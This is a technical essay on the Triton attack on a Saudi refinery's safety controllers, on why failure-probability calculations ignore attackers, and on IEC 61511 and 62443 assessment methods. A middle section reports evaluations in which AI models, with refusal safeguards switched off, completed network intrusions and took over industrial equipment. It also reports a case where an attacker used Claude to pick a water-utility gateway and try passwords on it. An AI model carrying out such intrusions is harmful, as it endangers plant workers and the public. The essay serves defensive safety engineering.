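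CISA's finding is better founded than the early claims, because Dragos had neither the injector nor the implant, and samvartaka had only the implant. ICS-CERT, a government team that later became part of CISA, had the injector in December 2017 and could see it making requests to the firmware and checking the answers, but was still investigating what those requests did.

ICS-CERT published the explanation in April 2018, after a joint investigation with Schneider Electric. Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Updates HatMan Attack Report* (2018) describes the updated report as nearly a complete rewrite that covers the malware's use of newly reported Triconex vulnerabilities.

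The flaw was a programming error in a firmware function, which accepted values from a control program without checking them properly. Invensys had claimed in 2010 that peer review of the Tricon's design and software eliminated the possibility of inadvertent or malicious faults. But reviewers looking for mistakes that affect normal operation can easily miss one that matters only when someone supplies hostile values.

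The early claim was correct about the first half of the attack. The intruders could load a program without exploiting a flaw, using only a computer on the safety network, knowledge of the protocol and a key left at PROGRAM. With those they could probably have replaced the safety program with one that never tripped the plant. Exploiting the flaw gave them access that remained after the key was turned and was harder for engineers to find.

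Fixing the flaw therefore blocks this route into the firmware, but an intruder could still load a harmful control program through an unauthenticated protocol. CISA found that the sample did not work on earlier or later firmware versions, but could not say whether adapting it or exploiting a different flaw would work on them. Newer Tricons also use a different type of processor, so an attacker would have to rewrite the code that runs on the controller.

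### Why the controllers tripped in August

The controllers reportedly tripped on 4 August because a validation check between the three processors failed. This explanation comes from early reporting, which samvartaka repeats. Jeffries and colleagues also attribute the shutdown to failed code validation. Neither account says what the check found.

CISA's tests suggest how the August trip might have happened. If the loader failed to write its program to the controller, it tried again, up to three attempts in total. In the tests, making more than one attempt caused at least one processor to fault. If the first attempt failed at Petro Rabigh, the retries could have left the processors in different states, which a comparison between them would detect. CISA does not link its result to the August trip, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

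The Tricon can keep running after it loses one processor, so a single fault should have caused an alarm, not a shutdown. Perhaps more than one processor faulted, or perhaps failing this check stops the whole controller. The published analyses do not establish why the controller shut down.

Triton was able to switch off the Tricon controller's firmware check. The controller's redundancy exposed the intruders' mistake, but a comparison between its three processors would have found nothing wrong if all three had received the same code without an error. Jeffries and colleagues therefore overstate the Tricon's protection when they write that the malware was unable to bypass its internal security mechanisms. ICS-CERT warned in 2017 that it had no reason to believe the bugs remained unfixed.

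Dragos argued that defeating a safety system's security does not necessarily make the plant unsafe, as long as the system still fails safe. The August trip fits that argument, since the plant stopped without damage. But the argument applies only when the intruder causes the controller to fail. If the intruder leaves the controller running with a trip limit of 30 bar instead of 12, no failure triggers a shutdown, and the operators have no reason to think anything has changed.

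### The missing payload and the evidence on intent

The implant gave the intruders a way to deliver further code, but investigators recovered none. samvartaka attributes this to the plant discovering the intruders while they were still preparing the implant. In 2017, Dragos described two files as containing replacement logic for the safety system, though it had not seen them. CISA's later analysis shows that they were the injector and the implant. No published part of Triton contains an instruction to raise a limit or block a trip at Petro Rabigh.

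Slowik suspected a second step, driving the process itself into a dangerous state. No one has published malware for that step, but CISA considers it "very likely" that someone had developed a further component, or separate malware, to attack a control system at the same time.

The physical evidence for that component is weak. One of Triton's files contains error-checking functions for other industrial protocols, which Triton does not use. CISA says that, in the worst case, this could be a sign of a second tool aimed at control systems, but that it cannot substantiate this. The file could equally have come from an unrelated project.

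Analysts have therefore had to infer the intruders' aim from their actions. The samvartaka blog gives two reasons for thinking that the intruders wanted to cause serious damage. They had compromised both the control system and the safety system, and they repeatedly tried to load particular code onto the safety controllers when they could simply have shut them down. The blog presents this aim as a hypothesis that the evidence strengthens but does not prove.

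In 2017 Dragos thought an attack on a safety system was more likely to shut down the plant than to damage it, because a shutdown is far easier to achieve. Almost any noticeable change to the controller will make operators stop the plant. To cause damage, an attacker has to know which trips prevent an accident and where no mechanical safeguard would act instead. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn all this by spying on a network.

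That argument about difficulty is strong, but it does not explain why these intruders used this tool. A hidden implant that works with the key at RUN suits people who intend to come back. They may have planned to disable trips at a chosen moment, or at that stage wanted only to study the safety program, since CISA also considers the implant valuable for reconnaissance.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques last revised in April 2026, still lists loss of safety as something the malware could cause. The evidence indicates that the intruders were building the means to disable the plant's automatic shutdowns without anyone noticing, but nothing published shows that they had chosen which ones to disable, or when.

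## Why the failure calculation does not hold against an attacker

Engineers use the beta factor to allow for causes that disable several processors at once. Raising this factor to cover an attack such as Triton does not work, even at the highest possible value, because the rest of the formula still describes parts that break at random.

### Two-out-of-three voting

For three identical processors that vote by majority, a simplified formula for the PFD is

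PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

Here λ is the rate per hour at which one processor develops dangerous hidden faults, which would prevent a trip and which the diagnostics do not detect. T is the number of hours between proof tests, the periodic tests that reveal such faults. β, the beta factor, is the share of these faults that disable all three processors together.

The squared term covers independent faults. A majority vote fails when two of the three processors are faulty at the same time, and Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* calculates the fraction of time this happens. Any of the three can fail first, so first faults occur at a rate of 3λ, and each stays hidden for T/2 on average. During that time either of the other two can fail, at a combined rate of 2λ. The group is then out of action for T/3 on average. Multiplying these terms gives 3λ × T/2 × 2λ × T/3 = (λT)².

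The factor (1 − β) removes the shared faults, which the second term counts separately. A shared fault disables the whole group at once, so it behaves like a fault in a single processor and stays hidden for T/2 on average. The full IEC 61508 formula, given in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6*, also accounts for repair time and for faults that the diagnostics detect.

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a processor develops one dangerous hidden fault every million hours on average, or about every 114 years. If technicians test once a year, T is 8,760 hours and λT is 0.00876. These are round figures for illustration, not data for the Tricon.

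| β | Independent faults | Shared faults | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00007 | 0.00009 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1 | 0.00006 | 0.00044 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |

Even at β = 0.02, shared faults make up more than half of the PFD, and at β = 0.1 nearly nine-tenths. At β = 1 the squared term disappears and leaves λT/2, the PFD of one processor. The other two processors then do nothing to lower the PFD, and the result drops from the SIL 3 band to SIL 2.

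Engineers calculate the shared term in different ways. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, doubles it for two-out-of-three voting, which gives about 0.00095 at β = 0.1, only just inside SIL 3. At β = 1 his formula would make three processors twice as likely to fail as one, so it is usable only for small values of β. A factor of two can decide whether a design meets its SIL, but it is much smaller than the effect of an attacker.

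### What the highest beta factor leaves out

The calculation leaves out an attack like Triton even when β is 1, meaning that every fault disables all three processors. β is a share of λ, the rate at which processors break, and Triton ran on working processors. If the hardware were perfect, λ and the calculated PFD would both be zero at any value of β, yet the intruders could have loaded the same code.

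Lundteigen and Rausand also list the assumption that times to failure follow an exponential distribution. The failure rate is then constant, so a working processor is as likely to fail in the next hour as in any other, whatever is happening in the plant. An intruder's actions have no such rate, because the intruder may do nothing for months and then act on every controller in one evening.

The T/2 in the formula depends on a proof test that ends the period in which a failure stays hidden. In this test, a technician typically simulates a high pressure and checks that the shutdown valve closes. A controller with an implant that leaves the trip logic alone until it receives a command would pass this test every year.

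The formula calculates the average fraction of time for which the processors could not trip the plant. The most serious problem is that this fraction equals the chance of failure on demand only if demands arrive independently of the state of the safety system. A cooling pump is no more likely to break down by accident when the SIS is disabled, but an attacker who has disabled the SIS can wait for the pump to break down or stop it deliberately.

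If an attacker disables a safety function for one hour in 20 years, the function's average unavailability from this cause is one hour in about 175,000, or 0.000006, which is better than SIL 4 requires. But if the attacker upsets the process during that hour, the function is certain to fail when it is needed.

### The vessel under attack

The same problem affects the LOPA for the pressurised vessel, which gave one accident in a million years from random failures. Suppose an attacker disables the SIS's automatic shutdown, then uses the control system to stop the cooling and close the valve that vents gas to the flare. The control loop can't contain the upset because it is causing it, so only the relief valve can still prevent a rupture.

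In this example, an attack succeeds when the attacker does both of these things. The attack column is based on an assumed rate of one successful attack every 100 years.

| | Random failures | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | 0.1 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Control loop fails | 0.1 | 1 |
| SIS fails | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accident | once in 1,000,000 years | once in 10,000 years |

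The attack happens a tenth as often as the loss of cooling but causes a hundred times as many accidents. The two would cause the same number of accidents if attacks succeeded once in 10,000 years. A team that leaves attacks out of its LOPA is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that successful attacks on this plant are much rarer than that.

Better safety hardware does not change the attack column. If the company replaced the SIL 2 function with one with a PFD of 0.001, accidents from random failures would fall to one in ten million years, but accidents from attacks would stay at one in 10,000 years. Extra processors or more frequent testing would also reduce only accidents from random failures, because the attacker's success does not depend on the figures they improve.

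The relief valve's PFD of 0.01 may also be too low. With the PFD of 0.1 that Bridges and colleagues report for relief valves with ordinary block valves, the attack would cause an accident every 1,000 years. Both figures apply only if the valve is large enough for the upset the attacker creates, which may be worse than any the designers considered.

### Compromise as time out of service

Engineers could instead count how long an undetected intrusion lasts, as they do for a seized valve. The two trips at Petro Rabigh, on 2 June and 4 August 2017, were 63 days apart. That is 0.9% of 20 years, a round figure for the life of a safety system. SIL 3 allows no more than 0.1% of the time, or about a week in 20 years. By this count, the intrusion alone would last nearly nine times as long as SIL 3 allows.

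This is an illustration, because no one has established that the controllers were compromised throughout. The June version of Triton disappeared when the processors lost power, and the refinery was not running for the first week. Idaho National Laboratory describes two months of "unimpeded access to the network", which does not imply control of the safety functions. An implant in the firmware also does not necessarily prevent a trip.

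The published evidence shows roughly when the intruders could have tried to make a trip fail, but not on how many days a trip would have failed. They had reached the engineering workstation by about 29 May and could load code onto any controller whose key was at PROGRAM. The period in which they had this access is arguably more relevant for a safety function, because a plant can't rely on a shutdown that works only if an intruder allows it.

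Early detection helps because it shortens the hidden period, as more frequent testing does. But Idaho National Laboratory thought Petro Rabigh could have understood the attack within ten days, and even ten days is 0.14% of 20 years, slightly more than SIL 3 allows.

An average over 20 years also measures only the added exposure to ordinary upsets. If intruders disabled the vessel's SIL 2 function for 63 days but did not cause an upset, the function's PFD over the 20 years would rise from 0.01 to about 0.019. The accident frequency would nearly double, to one in about 540,000 years. If they also caused an upset while the function was disabled, the chance of an accident on that occasion would be 1%, the chance that the relief valve fails. The average does not show this risk because it spreads the 63 days over the full 20 years.

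### Whether attacks can have a frequency

The attack column in the vessel example depends on how often attacks succeed, and safety engineers have no accepted way to estimate that. One approach is to estimate it anyway, as *Cyber LOPA* (2020) does by adding probabilities for security failures in the control system and the safety system to the usual method. It points out that existing LOPA practice ignores these failures, which amounts to setting their probabilities to zero, and that reduces its equation to the classical one.

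The result is an upper limit on how often the safety system may fail for physical reasons, given how often its security fails. In a simplified version for the vessel, suppose the company tolerates one accident in 100,000 years, and let a be the number of successful attacks per year. The PFD of the safety function can then be no higher than 0.1 − 100a. With no attacks, the limit is 0.1. At one successful attack in 2,000 years, it falls to 0.05. At one in 1,000 years it reaches zero, so only a safety system that never broke down would meet the target. If attacks succeeded more often, the plant would miss its target however reliable the hardware was.

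This is useful because the people who design the safety system and the people who secure it have to work from the same equation, but the value of a is hard to determine. *Cyber LOPA* proposes that a team can estimate the probability of an attack once it has fully specified the control system's hardware and software. At Petro Rabigh, such a specification would have missed much of what mattered, such as the badly configured firewall, the keys left in the PROGRAM position and the attackers' reason for choosing that refinery.

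A successful attack could alternatively count as a systematic failure, which the PFD does not include. It fits the definition fairly well, because the flaw that Triton's injector exploited was present in every copy of the affected firmware and only a design change removed it. On this view, engineers should handle attacks as they handle programming errors, through requirements for design and maintenance, and should not invent a rate for them.

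That avoids a false number, but design rules written to prevent honest mistakes may be too weak against an attacker. An ordinary systematic fault causes harm only when the conditions that trigger it happen to arise, which may be never, whereas an attacker looks for those conditions and sets them up. The Tricon had approval for SIL 3 functions when Triton's developers found the flaw. If attacks are left out of the PFD, the LOPA still produces a figure such as one accident in a million years, and a manager reading it may not know that it excludes attacks.

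In a consequence-driven assessment, the team assumes that the attack succeeds and identifies what would still prevent the accident, so it doesn't need to estimate how often attacks will happen. For the vessel, the remaining protection is the relief valve, and the team would concentrate on making it dependable. The drawback is that every scenario an attacker could cause looks equally urgent. A company with 50 plants and money to improve five still has to judge which plants attackers are likely to choose and able to reach.

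### What the known attacks support

A frequency estimate needs cases to count, and few attacks have damaged machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky listed for the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, ransomware or similar methods, and only a handful reached the machinery.

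In one attack, an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched valves in a refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Sending the commands was easy, but the intruder also had to know which valve positions would send liquid into a compressor and that the liquid would destroy it.

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, failed because an error in its target check made it delete itself. The security company Darktrace also found that the part meant to raise chlorine levels only added text to a configuration file. Help Net Security concludes that physical attacks have stayed rare because knowledge of industrial processes is scarce. This agrees with Dragos's argument in 2017 that damaging a plant is much harder than stopping it.

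These cases don't provide a reliable frequency. Suppose an analyst counted Petro Rabigh as one success in 100,000 plant-years, a total chosen only for illustration. The attack term for the vessel would then be a tenth of the random term, which might seem small enough to ignore. With only one event, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a fortieth of the estimate to five and a half times it. That is a range of more than a factor of 200, while LOPA requires each figure to be right to within about a factor of ten.

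Attackers also choose their targets, whereas the interval assumes they strike plants at random. An average over all plants may therefore be far too high for a small factory in a quiet region and far too low for a refinery that a hostile state has studied. It is unclear whether Petro Rabigh counts as a success, because the intruders installed Triton but never disabled a shutdown and upset the process. The case came to light only because the malware malfunctioned, so any count would miss intruders whose implants worked but have not yet been used.

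The rate is also changing. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported that over the previous six months attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had shut down a UK gas-turbine plant for four days. An average based on the years up to 2025 would have been little help in predicting these attacks.

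The record therefore counts against using any single attack frequency in a LOPA, but it does not suggest that every plant should expect a competent attack on its safety system. ZionSiphon shows that intent and access to a programming language are not enough to mount one. How long that remains true depends partly on whether attackers can get the missing skills from AI systems.

### AI systems and multi-step intrusions

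The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures these skills in simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one of them, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, could not complete Cooling Tower. According to The Decoder, it got stuck in the simulated office network and never reached the industrial part, so little could be learned from the result about its ability to attack controllers. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so.

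Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. No one was defending the network, and the model started with access to it. AISI's post doesn't mention a safety system on the network. The result is evidence that a model can carry an intrusion through to industrial control equipment without human help, but not that it could repeat what Triton's developers did inside a safety controller.

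AISI has since recorded much stronger results in the kind of network where Mythos Preview first got stuck. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that its designers tried to secure and planted no attack route in. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

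The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and no human team was watching the network. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal systems directly, when they should have had to break into other machines first. However, AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on these results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, but a plant with alert defenders would be a harder target.

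Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment. The best public evidence on such equipment comes from Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services and so has an interest in the subject. It built an isolated test plant with real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm, and gave AI models only the address ranges of the networks. The models met all eight test objectives, including taking control of the arm and moving it, though a person had to approve each physical action. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

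The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, much as Triton's loader used TriStation. One model found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. A LOPA team might treat those controllers as failing independently, but an intruder could reach all of them through the gateway. Some defences held for a time. One controller at first refused a command to stop, and a setting on the equipment itself blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely.

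Finding new flaws appears to be harder for the models. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that nine leading models all scored zero when Booz Allen tested them on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. Triton's injector needed a flaw of that kind. But AISI saw the Astra models devise and test new techniques in Zero Energy, so Booz Allen's result may not hold for the newest models. The intruders at Petro Rabigh could probably have replaced the safety program without exploiting any flaw.

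Attackers are already using AI against industrial targets, with mixed results. In an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, the attacker was looking for data to steal until Anthropic's Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target. Claude then tried common passwords on the gateway without success, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further. Recognising a gateway helps an attacker find the machinery, but the intruder at the food plant also knew how to destroy it. Help Net Security therefore overstates the model's contribution when it argues that Claude supplied the knowledge whose scarcity had kept such attacks rare.

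In August 2026, five US agencies warned that people were preparing attacks on Siemens S7 controllers with AI-generated scripts. According to the text on IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint site, the attackers' tools look like ordinary monitoring software but can read and change a controller's program. *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the warning covers Siemens's F-series safety controllers as well as its ordinary ones. The agencies describe reconnaissance and tool development, which is evidence that attackers are interested in such controllers but not that they have disabled a safety function.

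The test results cannot be converted into a number of attacks per year, because a plant's risk also depends on who wants to attack it and how well it is defended. But they suggest that any estimate of attack frequency, even a well-founded one, would soon be out of date. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models exceeded that trend. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects openly available models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027, and he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably obsolete.

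A LOPA team can still use an attack frequency as a threshold. The vessel meets its target of one accident in 100,000 years only if attacks succeed less often than about once in 1,100 years. The team can ask whether anyone can justify that figure for this plant and the attackers it may face over the next several years. If no one can, the team should assume the attack succeeds and give no credit to any layer the attacker could reach.

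## Assessing safety and security together under IEC 61511 and IEC 62443

A LOPA team must identify the layers an attacker could reach before it can deny them credit. IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, has required a security risk assessment of the SIS since 2016, but it lets companies choose the method. Much of the procedure for this assessment comes from IEC 62443, the standard for the cybersecurity of industrial control systems.

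### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 treats independence mainly as a matter of equipment failure. Clause 9.4 requires a company to check that common-cause failures between protection layers, and between those layers and the control system, are rare enough to support the risk reduction the company claims. The check covers independence, diversity and physical separation. Under clause 11.2.4, a control system that does not meet the standard must be separate enough from the SIS not to compromise the safety functions.

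Separate control and safety systems may still exchange operating data. A team could try to satisfy these clauses by looking for shared sensors, power supplies and calibration tools, and never ask who can load a program onto the logic solver. Petro Rabigh had separate controllers for control and safety, but the intruders reached the safety controllers from a workstation.

Under clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, a team may not assume that dangerous control-system failures start accidents less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, about once in 11 years, unless the company builds the control system to that standard. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls this probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. The limit corrects optimism about faults, but it doesn't address an intruder who uses a working control system to cause the upset.

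The second edition of IEC 61511-1, published in 2016, added two clauses on security. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) explains the six parts of the first, clause 8.2.4. The company must describe the devices it is assessing, including anything connected to the SIS, identify the threats and vulnerabilities, and describe the possible consequences and their likelihood. It must also consider every phase from design to maintenance, decide what further risk reduction it needs, and record the measures taken. exida's *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System (SIS)* notes that the threats include intentional attacks on hardware and application programs. The second, clause 11.2.12, requires the design of the SIS to provide "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks".

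For the pressurised vessel, the assessment would cover the logic solver, its engineering workstation, the technicians' laptops and any control-system computer that can communicate with them. A similar assessment at Petro Rabigh should have found that a workstation gave access to the safety controllers and that staff had left the controllers' key switches in the PROGRAM position. Nothing published shows whether the company carried one out.

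These clauses are much vaguer than the rules for random failures. The standard sets a range of permitted PFDs for a SIL 2 function and requires a calculation, but it has no scale for "necessary resilience". It also requires the likelihood of an attack, which safety engineers have no accepted way to estimate. Cusimano and Gale, whose consultancy carries out such assessments, counted 479 pages in the documents the standard refers readers to and found no concise guidance in them. A 2022 conference abstract, *IEC 62443 Flows into IEC 61511*, still reported confusion about how to apply the new requirement.

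### What Triton changed

These requirements were in print before the intruders first loaded Triton in June 2017, so the attack did not cause them. Control Global's *Secure the SIS* attributes the new clauses to a shift from mostly physical and internal threats to attackers who could be anywhere in the world. The International Society of Automation (ISA) had issued ISA-TR84.00.09, a technical report on the same subject, in 2013. MESA (2017) reported in March 2017 that the committee had approved a second edition. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published OG-0086, its guidance for inspectors, in the same month.

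The attack made the work seem more urgent. Cusimano and Gale list it with Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid as events that increased the pressure to assess safety systems. Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a white paper from a UK supplier of control systems, relies more heavily on the Triton attack. Capula says the attackers uploaded logic designed to disable safety functions, and presents a furnace scenario with raised trip limits as structurally identical to the attack. Investigators never recovered any such logic, so the scenario is a reasonable warning but not a description of what happened.

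iTeh Standards' *MT 61511*, the page for the IEC 61511 maintenance team, still describes the standard's 2016 edition. The parent standard, IEC 61508, does have a public revision timetable. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date for its third edition.

That revision will leave most of the security work to other documents. According to IEC's draft scope, the series has no binding requirements for malevolent action outside the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers readers to IEC 62443. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a 2022 post to a system-safety mailing list, a member of the German standards committees complained that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out" of an earlier draft.

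There is a case for the division, because attack techniques change much faster than a standard last revised in 2010, and two sets of security rules could contradict each other. But it also lets a manufacturer have a controller certified for SIL 3 functions, as the Tricon was, without showing that it resists an attacker.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (the communication paths between zones). Part 3-2 defines the work needed to assess them but does not prescribe a single technique. *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, 2021) summarises several methods a company can use.

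The company first decides what to assess. For the vessel, this would be the DCS, the SIS, their workstations, the historian and the links to the office network. It then makes an initial estimate of the worst that could happen if an attacker took over this equipment, which for the vessel is a rupture and a release of flammable gas.

Next the team divides the systems into zones. The office network, the buffer zone, the control system and the safety system might each form one, with firewalls on the conduits between them. Part 3-2 requires safety equipment to have its own zone. If the company can't separate it, the whole mixed zone counts as safety-related. A workstation that can program both the DCS and the SIS would therefore put the two systems in one zone, even if their controllers are separate.

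If the first estimate exceeds the risk the company tolerates, the team assesses each zone and conduit in detail. It identifies who might attack, by what route and with what result, then sets a target security level (SL).

| Security level | Attacker the zone should resist |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Someone who breaches security casually or by accident |
| SL 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
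| SL 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
| SL 4 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and high motivation |

The people who wrote Triton had the skills of at least an SL 3 attacker, and SL 4 describes them better if a state paid for the work.

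Suppose the company sets SL 3 as the target for the safety zone and compares it with the level the zone achieves in seven areas: authentication, control over what users may do, integrity, confidentiality, restriction of data flows, response to events, and availability. A good firewall may meet SL 3 for restricting data flows, but from SL 2 upwards the standard also requires devices and software to identify themselves, and the version of TriStation that Triton used had no authentication. The company would have to replace the equipment, add other countermeasures to compensate for the gap, or justify accepting it.

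IEC 62443 also distinguishes the security level a product can provide from the level a plant achieves with it. The Tricon's key switch, for example, could block program changes, but only if someone turned the key. A plant can quickly fall below its target level without replacing any equipment, which is why IEC 62443 also covers how companies manage security. Gas Processing News' *Update to ISA/IEC 62443 Standards addresses organization-wide cybersecurity* (2025) reports a new edition of part 2-1, which deals with the owner's security programme. Automation World's *ISA Releases New Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Control Systems Protection* (2025) describes a technical report on protecting systems throughout their life.

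### Why a security level is not a SIL

Safety integrity levels (SILs) and security levels (SLs) both run from 1 to 4, but they are not equivalent. A SIL is based on the probability that a single safety function fails, while an SL is based on how capable an attacker a zone should resist. SL 2 therefore does not mean that one attack in 100 succeeds, and SL 3 is not ten times as secure as SL 2.

A LOPA team therefore can't multiply by a security level. Raising the vessel's safety zone from SL 2 to SL 3 would presumably make attacks succeed less often, but the standard gives no factor for the reduction. The company also can't easily check the reduction afterwards. It can compare a PFD with the number of times its valves stuck in testing, but a zone with no known breach may simply not have attracted a capable attacker.

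Capula tells operators that security levels "must align with SIL requirements". This is sound advice if it means that both should follow from the same hazard, but misleading if it means that a SIL 3 function needs SL 3. A SIL 3 function built from hard-wired relays has no program for an intruder to change. If a SIL 1 function shares a logic solver with twenty others, its zone needs a security level high enough for the worst accident that any of those functions is meant to prevent.

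### Methods that join the two assessments

Two of the available documents cover how to organise the work. The current edition of ISA-TR84.00.09 is ISA's *Cybersecurity Related to the Safety Lifecycle* (2024), although HSE's web page still lists the 2013 edition. Bassett (2025), in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle*, explains that the report adds security activities to every phase of the safety lifecycle and covers alarms and interlocks as well as the SIS. IEC TR 63069, published as IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), sets out principles for using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, and deals with terms such as "risk" that the two disciplines use differently.

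The other four are procedures that a team can apply to a particular plant.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA-TR84.00.09 | The plant's safety lifecycle | Add security tasks to each phase | A joint plan for safety and security work |
| IEC TR 63069 | Separate safety and security requirements | Apply common principles and resolve conflicts | Compatible requirements |
| Cyber hazard study | Network survey and known accident scenarios | Discuss threats to each zone in a workshop | Ranked risks and countermeasures |
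| Security review of a hazard study | Completed hazard study | Ask whether an attacker could cause each scenario and defeat every safeguard | A security level, or a safeguard beyond the attacker's reach |
| Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven method | The company's most critical functions | Choose the worst events, trace the attack routes and redesign | Engineering changes for a few events |
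| HSE's OG-0086 | Equipment inventory and network diagram | Classify zones by accident potential and assign countermeasures | A list of existing and missing countermeasures |

In a hazard study, specialists go through a plant's drawings and ask what could go wrong, what would follow and which safeguards would prevent it. LOPA usually takes its scenarios from such a study. Morella (2019) points out in *CyberPHA* that these studies typically leave out attacks as initiating events. A cyber hazard study covers these attacks by starting from the network.

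Cusimano and Gale describe six phases: agreeing the scope, visiting the site, analysing the findings, holding a workshop, reporting and making the changes. They consider a questionnaire inadequate for a system that protects lives, and want the team to examine how the equipment is actually connected. In the workshop, the team might take "vessel ruptures" from the existing hazard study and ask how a contractor's infected laptop could lead to that. The team then rates the severity on the same scale as the hazard study, and the likelihood of each threat relative to the others.

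Cusimano and Gale disagree with people who say that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a deliberate act. They argue that security planners for the Olympic Games do so by considering threats and vulnerabilities separately. But this method still needs figures for each, and Cusimano and Gale accept that there is no database of frequencies for cyber events. Their ranking can help a company decide whether to fix the laptops or the firewall first, but it can't establish that the vessel meets a target of one accident in 100,000 years.

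OG-0086 avoids the difficulty by leaving out likelihood. The team decides which zones could contribute to a major accident or the loss of an essential service, lists the threats to each, and checks the countermeasures against HSE's expectations. Allen (2022), in *Cyber Security*, illustrates the drawback with two zones that could cause the same accident. One is connected to the internet, and the other can be reached only by someone who enters a controlled area with a USB device. OG-0086 would put both in the same category. It also does not test whether the countermeasures are strong enough. Allen works for ABB, which offers such assessments, but both criticisms follow from the procedure.

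Allen's example contains another risk. It classifies the buffer zone as unable to cause a major accident, because firewalls separate it from the hazardous equipment, and so drops it from the later steps. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders got through a badly configured firewall in that part of the network. OG-0086 has a category for zones that support safety indirectly, and a careful team would put the buffer zone there.

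Idaho National Laboratory's method begins with the events a company could least tolerate. The team maps the equipment, people and suppliers involved in each, works out how a capable attacker would cause it, and changes the engineering to prevent it or limit the damage. This suits defending against attackers like Triton's developers, who studied one type of controller in depth. But the method takes so much work that a company can apply it to only a few events. A hazard that would kill two people might be left out at a site where another could kill a hundred.

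### The vessel in a security review

Edward Marszal and Jim McGlone developed the security review of existing hazard studies, which requires less new work. ISA (2016) describes it as a way to choose a security level, much as LOPA is used to choose a SIL. For each scenario in the hazard study, the team asks whether someone in control of the plant's computers could start it, and then whether they could defeat every safeguard.

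Marszal's *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack* classifies anything that depends on a microprocessor as hackable and a mechanical device, such as a relief valve, as not hackable. This test gives the following results for the vessel.

| Item in the hazard study | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling | Yes | The control system can stop the cooling pump |
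| Control loop | Yes | An intruder can close the valve to the flare |
| Alarm and operator response | Yes | The operators rely on screens an intruder can alter |
| Automatic shutdown by the SIS | Yes | An intruder can change the logic solver's program |
| Relief valve | No | A spring and the gas pressure operate it |

The attacker cannot reach the relief valve, so the scenario as a whole is not hackable and does not require a particular security level. If the designers had relied on a second automatic shutdown instead of the relief valve, the attacker could defeat every safeguard. The team could then either assign a security level to the zones involved, higher for more severe consequences, or recommend a device that no program controls.

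A team can complete the review without estimating an attack frequency, using a document the plant already has. The review also shows why a second programmable layer adds little protection against this kind of attacker, even if that layer improves the LOPA result.

However, the yes-or-no answer does not account for failures of the relief valve itself, which would still let some attacks rupture the vessel. A company should therefore protect the safety zone even when the answer is "not hackable."

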